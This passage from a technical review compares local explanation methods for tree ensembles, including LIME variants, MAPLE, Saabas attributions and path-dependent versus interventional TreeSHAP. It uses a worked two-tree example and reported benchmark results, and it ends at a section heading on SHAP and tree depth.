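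Their alternative, Local Surrogate, searches outwards from the input until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class. It then draws copies evenly in a ball around that point and fits the linear formula there. In the step example, the copies lie evenly between −r and r for some radius r. The line crosses 0.5 exactly at zero and has an R² of 0.75 whatever the radius, so the method finds the threshold reliably. Its slope is 0.75 ÷ r, so the weight it gives x still depends on an arbitrary choice of radius.

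Laugel and colleagues tested the method on forests of 200 trees. They scored each surrogate on points whose distance from the input was within 5% of the distance to the farthest row. The score was AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
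|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Local Surrogate beat default LIME in AUC by 0.10 to 0.18 on these forests and by 0.08 on the crescents. Tuning LIME's width recovered little of the difference, so the problem was mainly where LIME drew its copies. AUC measures only whether the surrogate puts points in the right order, so a surrogate with coefficients ten times too large could score 1.00 and still give the wrong size for each feature's effect.

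Shrestha and colleagues measured the size of the errors instead. Their method, HF-LIME, changes both the sampling and the formula, and they compared it with LIME and LEMON, an earlier method that changes only the sampling. On forests of 200 trees trained on five datasets, at LIME's default width, the typical error in the predicted probability was 0.19 to 0.38 for LIME (0.30 on average), 0.07 to 0.15 for LEMON (0.11) and 0.04 to 0.09 for HF-LIME (0.07). Better sampling alone therefore accounts for about five-sixths of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME. The paper's main result, a 32% reduction in error, is relative to LEMON and covers neural networks and a simple probabilistic classifier as well as forests. Against LIME the reduction is 65%.

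Shrestha and colleagues scored every surrogate on 50,000 new points drawn in the way that LEMON and HF-LIME draw their copies. This favours those two methods, but it is a suitable test because a local explanation is supposed to hold near the input. The results for narrow neighbourhoods are harder to interpret. At a width of 0.1, average error on the forests falls to 0.09 for LIME and 0.02 for HF-LIME, but a forest's output barely changes over such a small area. A constant might do about as well, and the comparison does not include one.

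### Surrogates that can bend

The other change in HF-LIME replaces the straight line with a chain of connected line segments, which a method called multivariate adaptive regression splines fits automatically. Each segment begins or ends at a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of a point and rises in a straight line on the other. Two hinges can imitate a step closely:

g(x) = [max(0, x + δ) − max(0, x − δ)] ÷ 2δ

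This function is 0 below −δ, rises to 1 between −δ and δ, and then stays at 1. For a small δ it matches the step model almost everywhere, and a plot of it would show the threshold. But HF-LIME reduces the surrogate to one number per feature by combining the coefficients of the pieces that use the feature, which here are +1 ÷ 2δ and −1 ÷ 2δ. If the method adds them, x gets zero even though it determines the whole output, so the closer fit helps only a reader who also sees the fitted function.

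Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit a small decision tree to the copies, then soften it by replacing each yes-or-no split with a smooth transition. This lets them adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together to match the model's outputs. On California house-price data, the average R² was 0.297 for a linear surrogate, 0.890 for an ordinary decision tree and 0.960 for the softened tree.

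The model being explained was a neural network with four hidden layers, so these numbers do not measure how well any surrogate fits a tree ensemble. A tree-shaped surrogate might fit a forest even better, since it can copy a jump exactly, but the experiments do not test this. Trees were not always the best surrogates for the neural network either. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored 0.865, the softened tree 0.713 and the ordinary tree 0.506. On the wine data, no surrogate scored above 0.52. The best type of surrogate depends on the shape of the model near the input, which the analyst does not know in advance.

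Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, keep the linear formula but state where it applies. Their surrogate is a decision tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf. The explanation is the formula in the input's leaf and the conditions that lead to that leaf. Anchors, a rule-based successor to LIME, gives only conditions. They generate copies of the input with a neural network trained on its nearest neighbours in the data, so that the copies resemble real rows.

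They explained one prediction from a random forest trained on 10,000 loans with 75 features. The surrogate applied to borrowers who had opened more than 3.5 accounts in the past two years and were using at most 81.4% of their available credit. When they raised credit use above 81.4%, a different formula applied, with different features at the top. This borrower was at 78%, so an ordinary LIME explanation might not have shown that a small change in credit use would make it obsolete. The 81.4% threshold belongs to the surrogate, and the loan example does not establish that the forest's own behaviour changes there. In the example model, a surrogate of this kind that split at X2 = 0 would be exactly right where X2 is below 0. Where X2 is above 0, it would need another split at X1 = 0, because a sloping line cannot reproduce the jump from 1 to 2.

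### Different answers on repeat runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so explaining the same prediction twice can give different answers. The step example shows why narrow neighbourhoods make this worse. At a spread of 0.25, only about 3 copies in 100,000 fall below zero. About 85% of runs with 5,000 copies contain none and give a slope of exactly 0. Most of the others contain one and give a slope of about 0.003. The average over many runs matches the formula's 0.0005, but a single run is unlikely to give that value.

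LEAF, a set of tests by Amparore and colleagues, measures this instability and other properties. It runs an explanation method 50 times on the same input and compares the features that each pair of runs selects. The score for a pair is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If two runs select four features each and have three in common, the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The score doesn't include the coefficients, so two runs that select the same features score 1 even if each feature raises the output in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

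In one example, Amparore and colleagues explained a forest of 50 trees that predicted from ten personal characteristics whether someone often consumed caffeine. The model's output for the person in the example was 0.72. When set to select four features, LIME did not choose the same ones on every run. SHAP did select the same features every time, though not the same ones as LIME. LEAF also scores how well an explanation predicts the model's class on nearby copies of the person's data, and on this measure LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375. Amparore and colleagues caution that this score favours LIME, which fits its formula to copies of the same kind.

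They also scored each explanation by using it to calculate the smallest change to the person's features that should bring the person to the border between classes, then running the model on the changed features. SHAP did better than LIME on this test, despite its poor score on nearby copies.

They then repeated the runs for 100 inputs, on four datasets and six types of model. Both methods gave unstable explanations for some inputs. On the caffeine data, LIME was highly stable only for the two linear types of model, and became more stable when it could list more features. SHAP was perfectly stable there because ten features are few enough for it to calculate every combination. On the datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, it had to sample combinations, and its explanations also varied between runs. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general. They tested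 the version of SHAP that works with any model, not the versions designed for trees, which do not need to sample combinations.

Some variants of LIME remove the randomness. DLIME, for example, picks real training rows by clustering them instead of generating copies. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. A method that returned zero for every feature would never change its answer. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that linear surrogates were almost perfectly stable on the Californian house prices, where they reproduced only 30% of the variance. The softened tree was slightly less stable but fitted far better. Instability is still a reason for distrust, because at most one of several conflicting answers can be right.

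### When a good average fit misleads

Local fidelity is averaged over the whole neighbourhood, but readers apply an explanation more narrowly. If a lender cites someone's income and debt as the reasons for a decision, that person will expect others with the same income and debt to get the same decision. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measure the two properties separately. *Fidelity error* is the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs over all the copies. *Relevance error* is the average squared difference between the model's output for the input and its outputs for the copies that the surrogate scores the same as the input. Those copies include every one that matches the input on all the features in the explanation.

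The example model shows how the two can conflict. For an input in cell A, with a very wide neighbourhood and a surrogate limited to one feature, X1 reproduces 42% of the variance and X2 reproduces 36%, so the better-fitting surrogate uses X1. Yet among copies that share this person's side of X1, 34% have an output of 2.03 and 66% have an output of 1, while every copy that shares this person's side of X2 has an output of 2.03. The better-fitting surrogate therefore uses X1, which has no effect on this person's output, and leaves out X2, which determines it.

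Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with a method that finds the best linear formula that gives exactly the model's output at the input, a condition called anchoring. They explained ten predictions on each of 16 datasets, with five coefficients per explanation. LIME's fidelity error was often lower, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on Compas. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3 to the anchored formula's error. On a dataset for matching duplicate records of places, the relevance error was 0.405 for LIME and 0.225 for the anchored formula. The individual figures are imprecise because each dataset had only ten inputs, with large differences between them, but the direction of the difference in relevance error was almost always the same.

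LIME's formula differed from the model's output at the input in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, where the two classes are −1 and +1, the gap was larger than 1, which can put the formula's output on the other class's side. The gap tended to be larger when LIME's fidelity exceeded the anchored formula's by more, with a correlation of 0.92. The step example has the same trade-off, since the spread with the highest R² gives a line that outputs 0.60 at the input instead of 1.

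Anchoring also guarantees a limit on the relevance error relative to the overall fidelity error. In the main tests by Koriche and colleagues, each feature in a copy keeps the input's value with a probability of 73%, so all five features in an explanation keep their values in about 21% of copies. On those copies an anchored formula gives the model's output for the input, so its fidelity error there is the relevance error. The relevance error can therefore be at most 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8, times the overall fidelity error, which would happen if all of the formula's error fell on these copies. The ratio never exceeded 1.95 for the two anchored methods they tested, but it reached 5.2 on one dataset for LIME, which has no such guarantee.

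All of their models were neural networks. The definitions and the guarantee use only a model's outputs, so they also apply to tree ensembles, but LIME's disadvantage could be larger or smaller on a forest.

A perfectly anchored explanation can still explain nothing. In *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) give the example of a formula that sets every feature's coefficient to zero and puts the model's whole output into the constant term. They therefore score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs at points near the input. This does not fully solve the problem for a tree ensemble, because the constant formula also predicts nearby outputs almost perfectly if the neighbourhood fits inside one box.

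### Letting a forest choose the neighbourhood

All of these methods require someone to choose a distance. Plumb and colleagues avoid this with MAPLE, which uses a random forest to decide which training rows count as neighbours. Two rows are close if they often land in the same leaf, however far apart their values are. For an input x and a forest of K trees, the weight of training row i is

w(i) = (1/K) × sum over trees of [1 ÷ (number of training rows in x's leaf) if row i is in that leaf, otherwise 0]

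MAPLE fits a linear formula to the training rows, weighting each row as its forest does when it averages training outcomes to make a prediction. The formula uses the features that reduce variance most at the roots of the trees. To explain another model, MAPLE trains its forest on that model's outputs instead of the real outcomes.

The two-tree forest in the example model illustrates such a neighbourhood. Suppose there are 100 training rows, with 33 in cell A, 1 in B, 27 in C and 39 in D. For an input in cell A, the three-leaf tree puts the 34 rows of A and B in one leaf, and the four-leaf tree puts the 33 rows of A in their own leaf. Each row in A gets a weight of (1/34 + 1/33) ÷ 2 = 0.0299, the row in B gets (1/34) ÷ 2 = 0.0147, and the rows in C and D get zero.

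Every row with any weight has an output of 2.03, so the fitted formula is a constant. It correctly gives zero to X1, but it also gives zero to X2, even though moving X2 across zero would lower the output by 1.03. The forest draws its neighbourhoods along its own thresholds, so MAPLE fits the formula only to rows on one side of a threshold, whereas LIME mixed rows from both sides.

Plumb and colleagues recognise this limitation and offer a way to detect it. If a feature has a coefficient of zero, the analyst can look at that feature's values among the rows with the most weight. For the input X1 = −0.5, X2 = −0.1, those rows have X2 values from −1 to 0. The input is near one end of that range, which suggests a nearby threshold. The analyst can also vary the feature's value in the input, because the set of influential rows changes abruptly near a threshold.

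The tests used random forests trained on 200 random points with five features, where only the first feature affected the outcome. When the outcome was linear in that feature, the 20 most influential rows were centred on the input, except near the ends of the range, and shifted smoothly as the input moved. When the outcome was a step function, the influential rows formed separate blocks with edges at the jumps. The weights of a forest can therefore reveal large jumps in a simple setting, but the tests did not include a forest with many features and thousands of small steps.

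Plumb and colleagues also compared MAPLE's accuracy with LIME's, but on a support vector model, which has a smooth output. At points very close to the input, MAPLE had lower error on seven of eight datasets. On housing data, for instance, its error was 0.206 and LIME's was 0.366. With a wider neighbourhood, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features.

MAPLE's explanations can also be long, because MAPLE doesn't limit the number of features. In the tests by Koriche and colleagues, the number of coefficients ranged from one on a dataset of medical charges to an average of 598 on a dataset of cancer drug responses.

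## Attributions computed from the trees themselves

LIME and MAPLE work from a model's outputs, so someone has to choose a neighbourhood or train a second forest to define one. A tree ensemble also stores its thresholds, its leaf values and the number of training rows that went each way at every split. Saabas's path method and TreeSHAP use this information to divide a single prediction among the features. Saabas's method adds up the changes in predicted value along the input's route through each tree. TreeSHAP averages such changes over every order in which the features could have appeared. Neither method draws random copies of the input, so both give the same answer on every run.

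### Credit along the path

Ando Saabas published the path method in a blog post and a software library, not in a paper. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) applied a related method to random forest classifiers. Every node of a tree has an average output, calculated from the training rows that reach it. At the root this is the tree's mean output, and at a leaf it is the prediction. The average changes at each split on the way down, and Saabas's method credits each change to the feature in the split:

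Saabas value of feature i = sum over the splits on i along the input's path of (average after the split − average before it)

The changes add up to the difference between the leaf and root values. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), by Markus Loecher, therefore describes a prediction as the global mean plus one contribution per feature. For an ensemble, the software adds or averages the trees' contributions.

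In cell C of the example model, X1 is below 0, X2 is above 0 and the output is 1. The three-leaf tree splits on X2 first. Its average goes from 1.740 at the root to 1.591 after that split and to 1 in the leaf, so X2 gets −0.149 and X1 gets −0.591. The four-leaf tree splits on X1 first, so its average goes from 1.740 to 1.567 and then to 1, which gives X1 −0.174 and X2 −0.567. The two trees compute the same function, but X1's attribution is about four times X2's in the first tree and about a third of X2's in the second.

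Lundberg and colleagues traced this to splits near the root getting too little credit. For example, a model might output 1 if conditions P and Q both hold and 0 otherwise, where each holds independently for half the inputs. If the tree tests P first, the average output for an input that meets both conditions rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. P therefore gets 0.25 and Q gets 0.5, although the output depends on both in the same way.

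A second problem is that a feature can become more important to the model while its Saabas value falls. If the output increases by 0.1 whenever Q holds, a training algorithm would test Q first, because Q separates the outputs better. The average output then goes from 0.3 to 0.6 after the test of Q and to 1.1 after the second test, so Q's value drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Lundberg and colleagues call a method *consistent* if this cannot happen.

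### Averaging over every order

Saabas's method uses one order of features, the one on the input's path. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players, uses all of them. It reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the change in the expected output when it appears, and averages over every order:

SHAP value of feature i = (1/M!) × sum over all orders of [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

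Here M is the number of features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Many orders have the same features before i, so the sum can also run over the sets S of features that come before i, each with the weight |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half.

For the model with conditions P and Q, each condition gets 0.375. After the change that favours Q, Q gets 0.425 and P still gets 0.375. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the values add up to the total, a player who never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game. The last property lets software explain an ensemble one tree at a time.

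The proof takes v as given, but a tree ensemble does not define one. The ensemble needs a value for every feature, so defining v requires a rule for handling "unknown" features. The two variants of TreeSHAP use different rules.

*Path-dependent* TreeSHAP uses the older shortcut for partial dependence. It follows the input's branch at splits on known features and averages both branches at splits on unknown ones, weighting each by its share of the training rows. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) notes that C4.5, an older algorithm for growing trees, treats missing values the same way.

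*Interventional* TreeSHAP calculates v the same way as exact partial dependence. It keeps the person's values for the known features, takes the rest from *background data* (a sample of real rows), and averages the outputs.

For the person in cell C, v is 1.740 when no feature is known and 1 when both are. The table gives v when only one feature is known, along with the resulting attributions. Its last row uses the true average output among people who share the known value, and assumes that position within a cell carries no further information.

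| Treatment of unknown features | v when only X1 is known | v when only X2 is known | SHAP for X1 | SHAP for X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on X2 first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on X1 first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Conditional average | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

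Every row sums to −0.740, the difference between this person's output and the mean. But under the path-dependent variant, the top feature differs between trees. The lender in the earlier example, which declines everyone in cell C, would give this applicant a different main reason depending on which feature the training algorithm happened to split on first.

The two middle columns show why. If the unknown feature is at the root, the training proportions are computed from all the training rows, so the path-dependent variant uses the interventional number. If the feature is lower down, the proportions are computed only from the rows that reached that node, so the variant uses the conditional number. Each tree mixes the two treatments in a way that depends on its shape.

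### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every set

The direct calculation requires v for every set of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the number of steps as T × L × 2^M for T trees with L leaves each and M features. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and 30 features, that is about 7 trillion steps for one prediction.

The path-dependent algorithm only has to consider the features on the path to each leaf, at most six for a leaf six levels down, because a tree gives no credit to features it doesn't split on. A set's Shapley weight depends only on its size, so the algorithm keeps a running total for each size of set instead of recording which sets would carry the input to a node. At depth 6, this replaces 64 sets with seven totals. Each new feature on the way down updates the totals. At the leaf, the algorithm takes each feature out of the totals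 in turn and computes how much difference it made. If a feature appears twice on a path, the algorithm removes its earlier entry before adding the new one.

The number of steps falls to T × L × D² for trees of depth D, or about 230,000 in the same example. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), the first paper on the method, gives T × L × (log L)² for balanced trees. The speedup matters most when an analyst explains a whole dataset. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods, which work with any model, would need almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data, which covers 10,745 visits and 333 features.

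The interventional algorithm compares the person with one background row at a time, so its cost is T × L × R steps for R background rows, as *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) sets out. For each leaf it asks which mixtures of the two rows would end up there. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give an example with a leaf worth 4 that a mixture reaches only if it has the person's age and the background row's blood sugar. In general, if a leaf worth w needs *a* values from the person and *b* from the background row, the credits are:

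- each of the *a* features gets w × (a − 1)! × b! ÷ (a + b)!
- each of the *b* features gets −w × a! × (b − 1)! ÷ (a + b)!

In their example, age gets +2 and blood sugar gets −2.

The same calculation for the person in cell C shows where the interventional values come from:

| Background row is in | Share of rows | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 33% | 0 | −1.03 |
| Cell B | 1% | −0.50 | −0.53 |
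| Cell C | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Cell D | 39% | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | −0.395 | −0.345 |

X1's credit comes almost entirely from comparisons with people in cell D, who differ from this person only in X1. X2's credit comes from comparisons with people in cell A. An interventional SHAP value is an average over comparisons with other people, so it changes if a different group is used for comparison.

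### What "exact" does and does not guarantee

Lundberg and colleagues call TreeSHAP exact because it computes the Shapley formula without sampling feature orders. This guarantees that the values add up to the output and are the same on every run. Their software, TreeExplainer, also did best in their own benchmark of local explanation methods. But exact computation does not show that the value function v was well chosen.

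Exactness does not guarantee *implementation invariance*, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as giving the same attributions to models with the same outputs for every input. Interventional SHAP has this property because it uses only the model's outputs. Path-dependent SHAP and Saabas's method do not, as the two trees show. The consistency guarantee is also limited, because it holds only for effects on v, which the path-dependent variant computes from the tree's structure. Replacing the four-leaf tree with the three-leaf tree leaves every feature's effect on the output unchanged, so under a consistent method neither feature's value should fall, yet X1's path-dependent value falls from −0.287 to −0.490.

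*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, by Filom and colleagues, gives a general result behind the example. Extending every threshold in a tree across the whole input space turns the boxes into a grid, and both variants are constant within each cell. Interventional values depend on the share of inputs in each cell, whereas path-dependent values depend on ratios between the shares of training rows in the leaves. The two agree if the features are independent, but otherwise more data does not make them converge. Liu and colleagues proved the same failure to converge. In their simulation of two features with a correlation of 0.3, the path-dependent variant's error stayed level as the training data grew, while the error of an exact method shrank.

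An implementation-invariant value can still mislead readers who take it as the effect of changing a feature. In cell A, X1 has no effect, yet interventional SHAP gives it −0.195, entirely because of background rows in cell D. If X1 is switched to the explained person's value first, X2 still has the background person's value, which is above 0, and the output falls from 2 to 1. If X2 is switched first, switching X1 changes nothing. X1 therefore gets the average of −1 and 0 for each row in cell D, which has 39% of the rows. Logicians have based a general objection to SHAP on cases like this. The three-leaf tree's Saabas value for X1 is zero here, which is correct as the effect of changing X1, but only because that tree happens to test X2 first; the four-leaf tree gives X1 −0.174.

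Lundberg and colleagues offer a more detailed output, SHAP *interaction values*, which separate each feature's own effect from its interactions. In cell A, X1's own effect is −0.39 and its interaction with X2 is +0.39. These sum to zero, so a reader who sees both can tell that X1 makes no difference once X2 is below 0. The ordinary SHAP value for X1 includes only half of the interaction, so it is −0.195. The drawback of interaction values is the length of the output, since 30 features have 435 pairs.

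### True to the model or true to the data

Interventional values are true to the model, while conditional values, which use the average output among people who share the known feature values, are true to the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the question.

They compared interventional and conditional values on linear models, for which both have simple formulas. The interventional value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. Conditional values share credit between correlated features. For the model x1 + 2 × x2 + 3 × x3, with every feature one unit above its mean of zero, the interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 are perfectly correlated, the conditional values are 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

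Chen and colleagues also predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it in the explanation, the conditional method gave it credit because it is correlated with the other measurements. They suggest that such attributions could reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had removed.

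Their loan example favours the interventional values. They trained a model of default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each method, and replaced up to ten features with their means, one at a time in ranked order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly certain for a linear model, because setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly its interventional value. The test therefore confirms that these values describe the effect of changing a feature in a linear model, but they may not do so in a model with interactions, such as the one with cell A.

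The other example favours the conditional values. The researchers took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. This advantage depended on the model. An elastic net, which keeps correlated genes together, itself spread the credit among them, so interventional values could also reflect the correlations.

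Lundberg and colleagues intended the path-dependent variant to approximate conditional values, but it doesn't credit features that the trees never use. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) measured the gap in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, using simulated data with 13 features for which they could calculate the true conditional importances. When the correlation between correlated features was 0.9, one feature absent from the simulation formula had a true share of 5.47%, but TreeSHAP averages gave it 0.09%. The relative squared error over all features rose from 0.004 at zero correlation to 0.151 at 0.9. The benchmark measures shares of variance and the TreeSHAP figures are average absolute values, so the two would differ slightly even for a perfect method, but that doesn't explain why the error was larger at the higher correlation.

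The path-dependent variant is therefore true to neither the model nor the data when features are correlated. Liu and colleagues show the consequence on census data about who earns more than $50,000. The path-dependent variant gave an interaction of zero between age and marital role for both husbands and wives of working age, while the exact calculation gave a slight positive effect for husbands and an effect near or just below zero for wives.

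Like partial dependence, interventional values have the weakness of using the model's output for unlikely combinations of features. If the model again output 5 in the nearly empty cell B, X1's interventional value in cell A would change from −0.195 to −0.804, while its conditional value would change only from −0.087 to −0.145. The larger figure is faithful to that model, since changing X1 would raise the output to 5, but almost no real applicant would trigger this behaviour.

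Users may not know which variant they are using. Liu and colleagues note that XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent one. The Python SHAP package also used it by default when Lundberg and colleagues wrote their paper, but its default was interventional by the time Filom and colleagues wrote theirs.

### The choice and size of the background data

Interventional SHAP explains the difference between one person and the people in the background data, so choosing different background data can change the sign of an attribution. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) simulates credit-bureau records in which a young credit file raises the risk of default if the applicant uses little of the available credit, and lowers it otherwise. The effect of one unit of youth on the risk score is 0.6 − 3.4 × utilisation, which changes sign at a utilisation of about 0.18.

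Suppose a boosted model had learned that formula exactly, and that the two features were uncorrelated in the background data. The SHAP value of file youth would then be

(youth − average youth) × (0.6 − 3.4 × the midpoint between the applicant's utilisation and the background average)

Suppose an applicant has a utilisation of 0.10 and a file one unit younger than average. If the background data contain all applicants, with an average utilisation of 0.40, the SHAP value for file age is −0.25, so the young file appears to count in the applicant's favour. If they contain only approved applicants, with an average of 0.20, the value is +0.09 and the young file counts against the applicant. At the applicant's own utilisation, a younger file raises the score by 0.26 per unit. Both SHAP values are calculated correctly, but they are based on different comparison groups, and a letter that cited the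 first would mislead the applicant about the effect of changing the feature.

The size of the background sample also matters. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows. In cell C, the interventional values of X1 and X2 differ by only 0.050. The difference calculated from a single background row has a standard deviation of 0.86, so with 100 random rows the standard error is 0.086, and about 28% of samples would rank X2 first. With 1,000 rows, about 3% would.

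Many analyses use no more than 100 background rows. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP package's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their experiments. Nadel and Wettenstein report that the package currently uses only the first 100 rows of a larger table, without warning the user. If the table is in date order, those rows may all be old, and the error is no longer random. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the results with 100 rows and with 200 to see whether they match. In their comparison, a sample of 50 rows gave errors above 30% on 18 of 96 datasets, twice as many as a sample of 100.

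Analysts kept samples small to limit computing time, because the original interventional algorithm processes every pairing of a person being explained with a background row. Liu and colleagues timed it on a small model with 20 trees, using the same rows as background and as people to explain. Increasing the rows from 1,000 to 8,000 raised the time from 4.9 to 295 seconds. The time for their own method, FastPD, rose only from about 0.2 to 1.3 seconds, because it processes the background rows once and then reuses the results for each person.

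Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, also separates the two steps. A leaf six levels down has six conditions, and a row either meets or fails each one, so there are only 64 possible patterns. WOODELF counts the background rows with each pattern, calculates the credit for each pairing of patterns, and then looks up the pattern of each row being explained. The result is exact for the whole background table. Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on 100 boosted trees of depth 6 with two datasets. The fraud data had 472,432 rows to explain and 118,108 background rows, and the network-intrusion data had 3.0 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows. The table also includes PLTreeShap, a 2023 algorithm that reads the background data only once, and GPUTreeShap, which processes each path in parallel on a graphics card.

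| Method for interventional SHAP | Fraud data | Network-intrusion data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package (estimate) | 10 days | 8 years |
| GPUTreeShap (estimate) | 14 hours | 3 months |
| PLTreeShap | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, graphics card | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to prefer the path-dependent variant or a tiny background sample for shallow boosted trees. Deep trees are harder because the number of pairings triples with each level, from 729 at depth 6 to about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that older methods may be faster for deep trees. Filom and colleagues have another exact method for CatBoost models, whose trees use the same comparison across a whole level. The leaves of such a tree form a grid, so they calculate the values for every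 leaf in advance from the training counts stored in the model, then look up those values to explain the prediction for a new person.

### Why Saabas and SHAP usually agree

Although a tree's shape can reverse an explanation, the older and simpler path method, Saabas, agreed closely with SHAP in a test on 164 public classification datasets. Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, trained random forests and XGBoost models on these datasets and calculated the correlation between each feature's Saabas and SHAP values over the rows. The correlations were very high for both kinds of model, and the random forests gave very similar rankings. Because many unimportant features had a correlation of almost exactly 1, Loecher and Qi repeated the analysis with only the features that made up 80% of the total importance.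 This dropped about half the features, but the correlations remained strong.

Loecher and Qi also tested the global scores by retraining models on random subsets of features and checking how well a subset's total importance predicted the model's loss. The two methods did almost equally well on every dataset. Loecher and Qi concluded that Saabas values are a reasonable substitute that takes far less computing time.

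This does not contradict the two-tree example, which compares one method on two trees, because Loecher and Qi compared two methods on the same trees. Saabas and path-dependent SHAP both depend on the order of the splits, so they tend to be wrong together. For cell C, both rank X1 first in the three-leaf tree and X2 first in the four-leaf tree. Over all the inputs to the three-leaf tree, the correlation between the two methods is 0.96 for X1 and 0.97 for X2, although in cell A they give X1 values of 0 and −0.195, respectively. A correlation can be high despite errors like that for a minority of people, and halving all of one method's values would not change the correlation.

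Random forests also bring the two methods closer together, because their trees split on features in different orders. If half the trees split on X2 first and half on X1, the average Saabas values in cell C are −0.382 and −0.358, which are exactly the conditional SHAP values. The average path-dependent values are −0.389 and −0.352, and the interventional values are −0.395 and −0.345. The three methods differed by as much as 0.2 on single trees but differ by only about 0.01 here. According to Lundberg and colleagues, Saabas values converge to SHAP values as the number of random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features goes to infinity. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) reports similar results for a local version of impurity importance in experiments with 1,000 completely random trees. Its scores had a correlation of at least 0.75 with those of the other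 methods for more than 90% of samples on four datasets and more than 80% on the other two.

Ordinary forests are finite and not completely random, so a strong preference for one root feature can still decide the explanation. In cell C, path-dependent SHAP ranks X1 first if more than 41% of the trees split on X2 at the root, and ranks X2 first otherwise. Boosted trees may vary less than the trees in a forest, since they are not each trained on an independent random sample, but Loecher and Qi found high correlations for them too. Depending on the same trees is enough to produce high correlations.

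Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either is right. Loecher and Qi had no known correct attributions to compare with, and they point out that both methods share the training-data bias of impurity importance. Loecher's 2020 paper proposed correcting this bias with the rows each tree had not seen during training, and MDI+ also uses those rows.

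## What can be proved about instance-level explanations

When comparisons between methods are inconclusive, mathematical proofs can partly settle how much an explanation reveals about the model. Most proofs so far are discouraging because they show that the same explanation can fit very different models.

### How an explanation can narrow down a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. The person starts with some background knowledge, for example that the model is a decision tree. The prediction for an input rules out every tree that gives that input a different output. The explanation then rules out every remaining tree that would have produced a different explanation.

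An explanation is *non-trivial* if it eliminates at least one model, which is a weak requirement. For example, the gradient of a tree (the slope of its output in each feature) is zero at almost every input, so a zero gradient eliminates only the trees with a threshold exactly at the input.

Günther and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. An explanation is *informative* if, when other inputs are drawn at random, it has a nonzero chance of ruling out some combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it leaves every combination possible.

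SHAP values can reveal a lot to someone who already knows a lot. Suppose a person in cell C of the example model knows the four cells and the share of inputs in each. The person's output is 1, and the interventional SHAP values are −0.395 for X1 and −0.345 for X2. If a, b and d are the unknown outputs in cells A, B and D, the sum of the SHAP values and the difference between them give two equations:

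- 0.33a + 0.01b + 0.39d = 1.470
- 0.34a − 0.40d = −0.110

If b is between 0 and 5, then a must be within 0.05 of its true value, 2.03, and d within 0.04 of its true value, 2. Without the explanation, a and d could have any value.

### SHAP values and the depth of the tree

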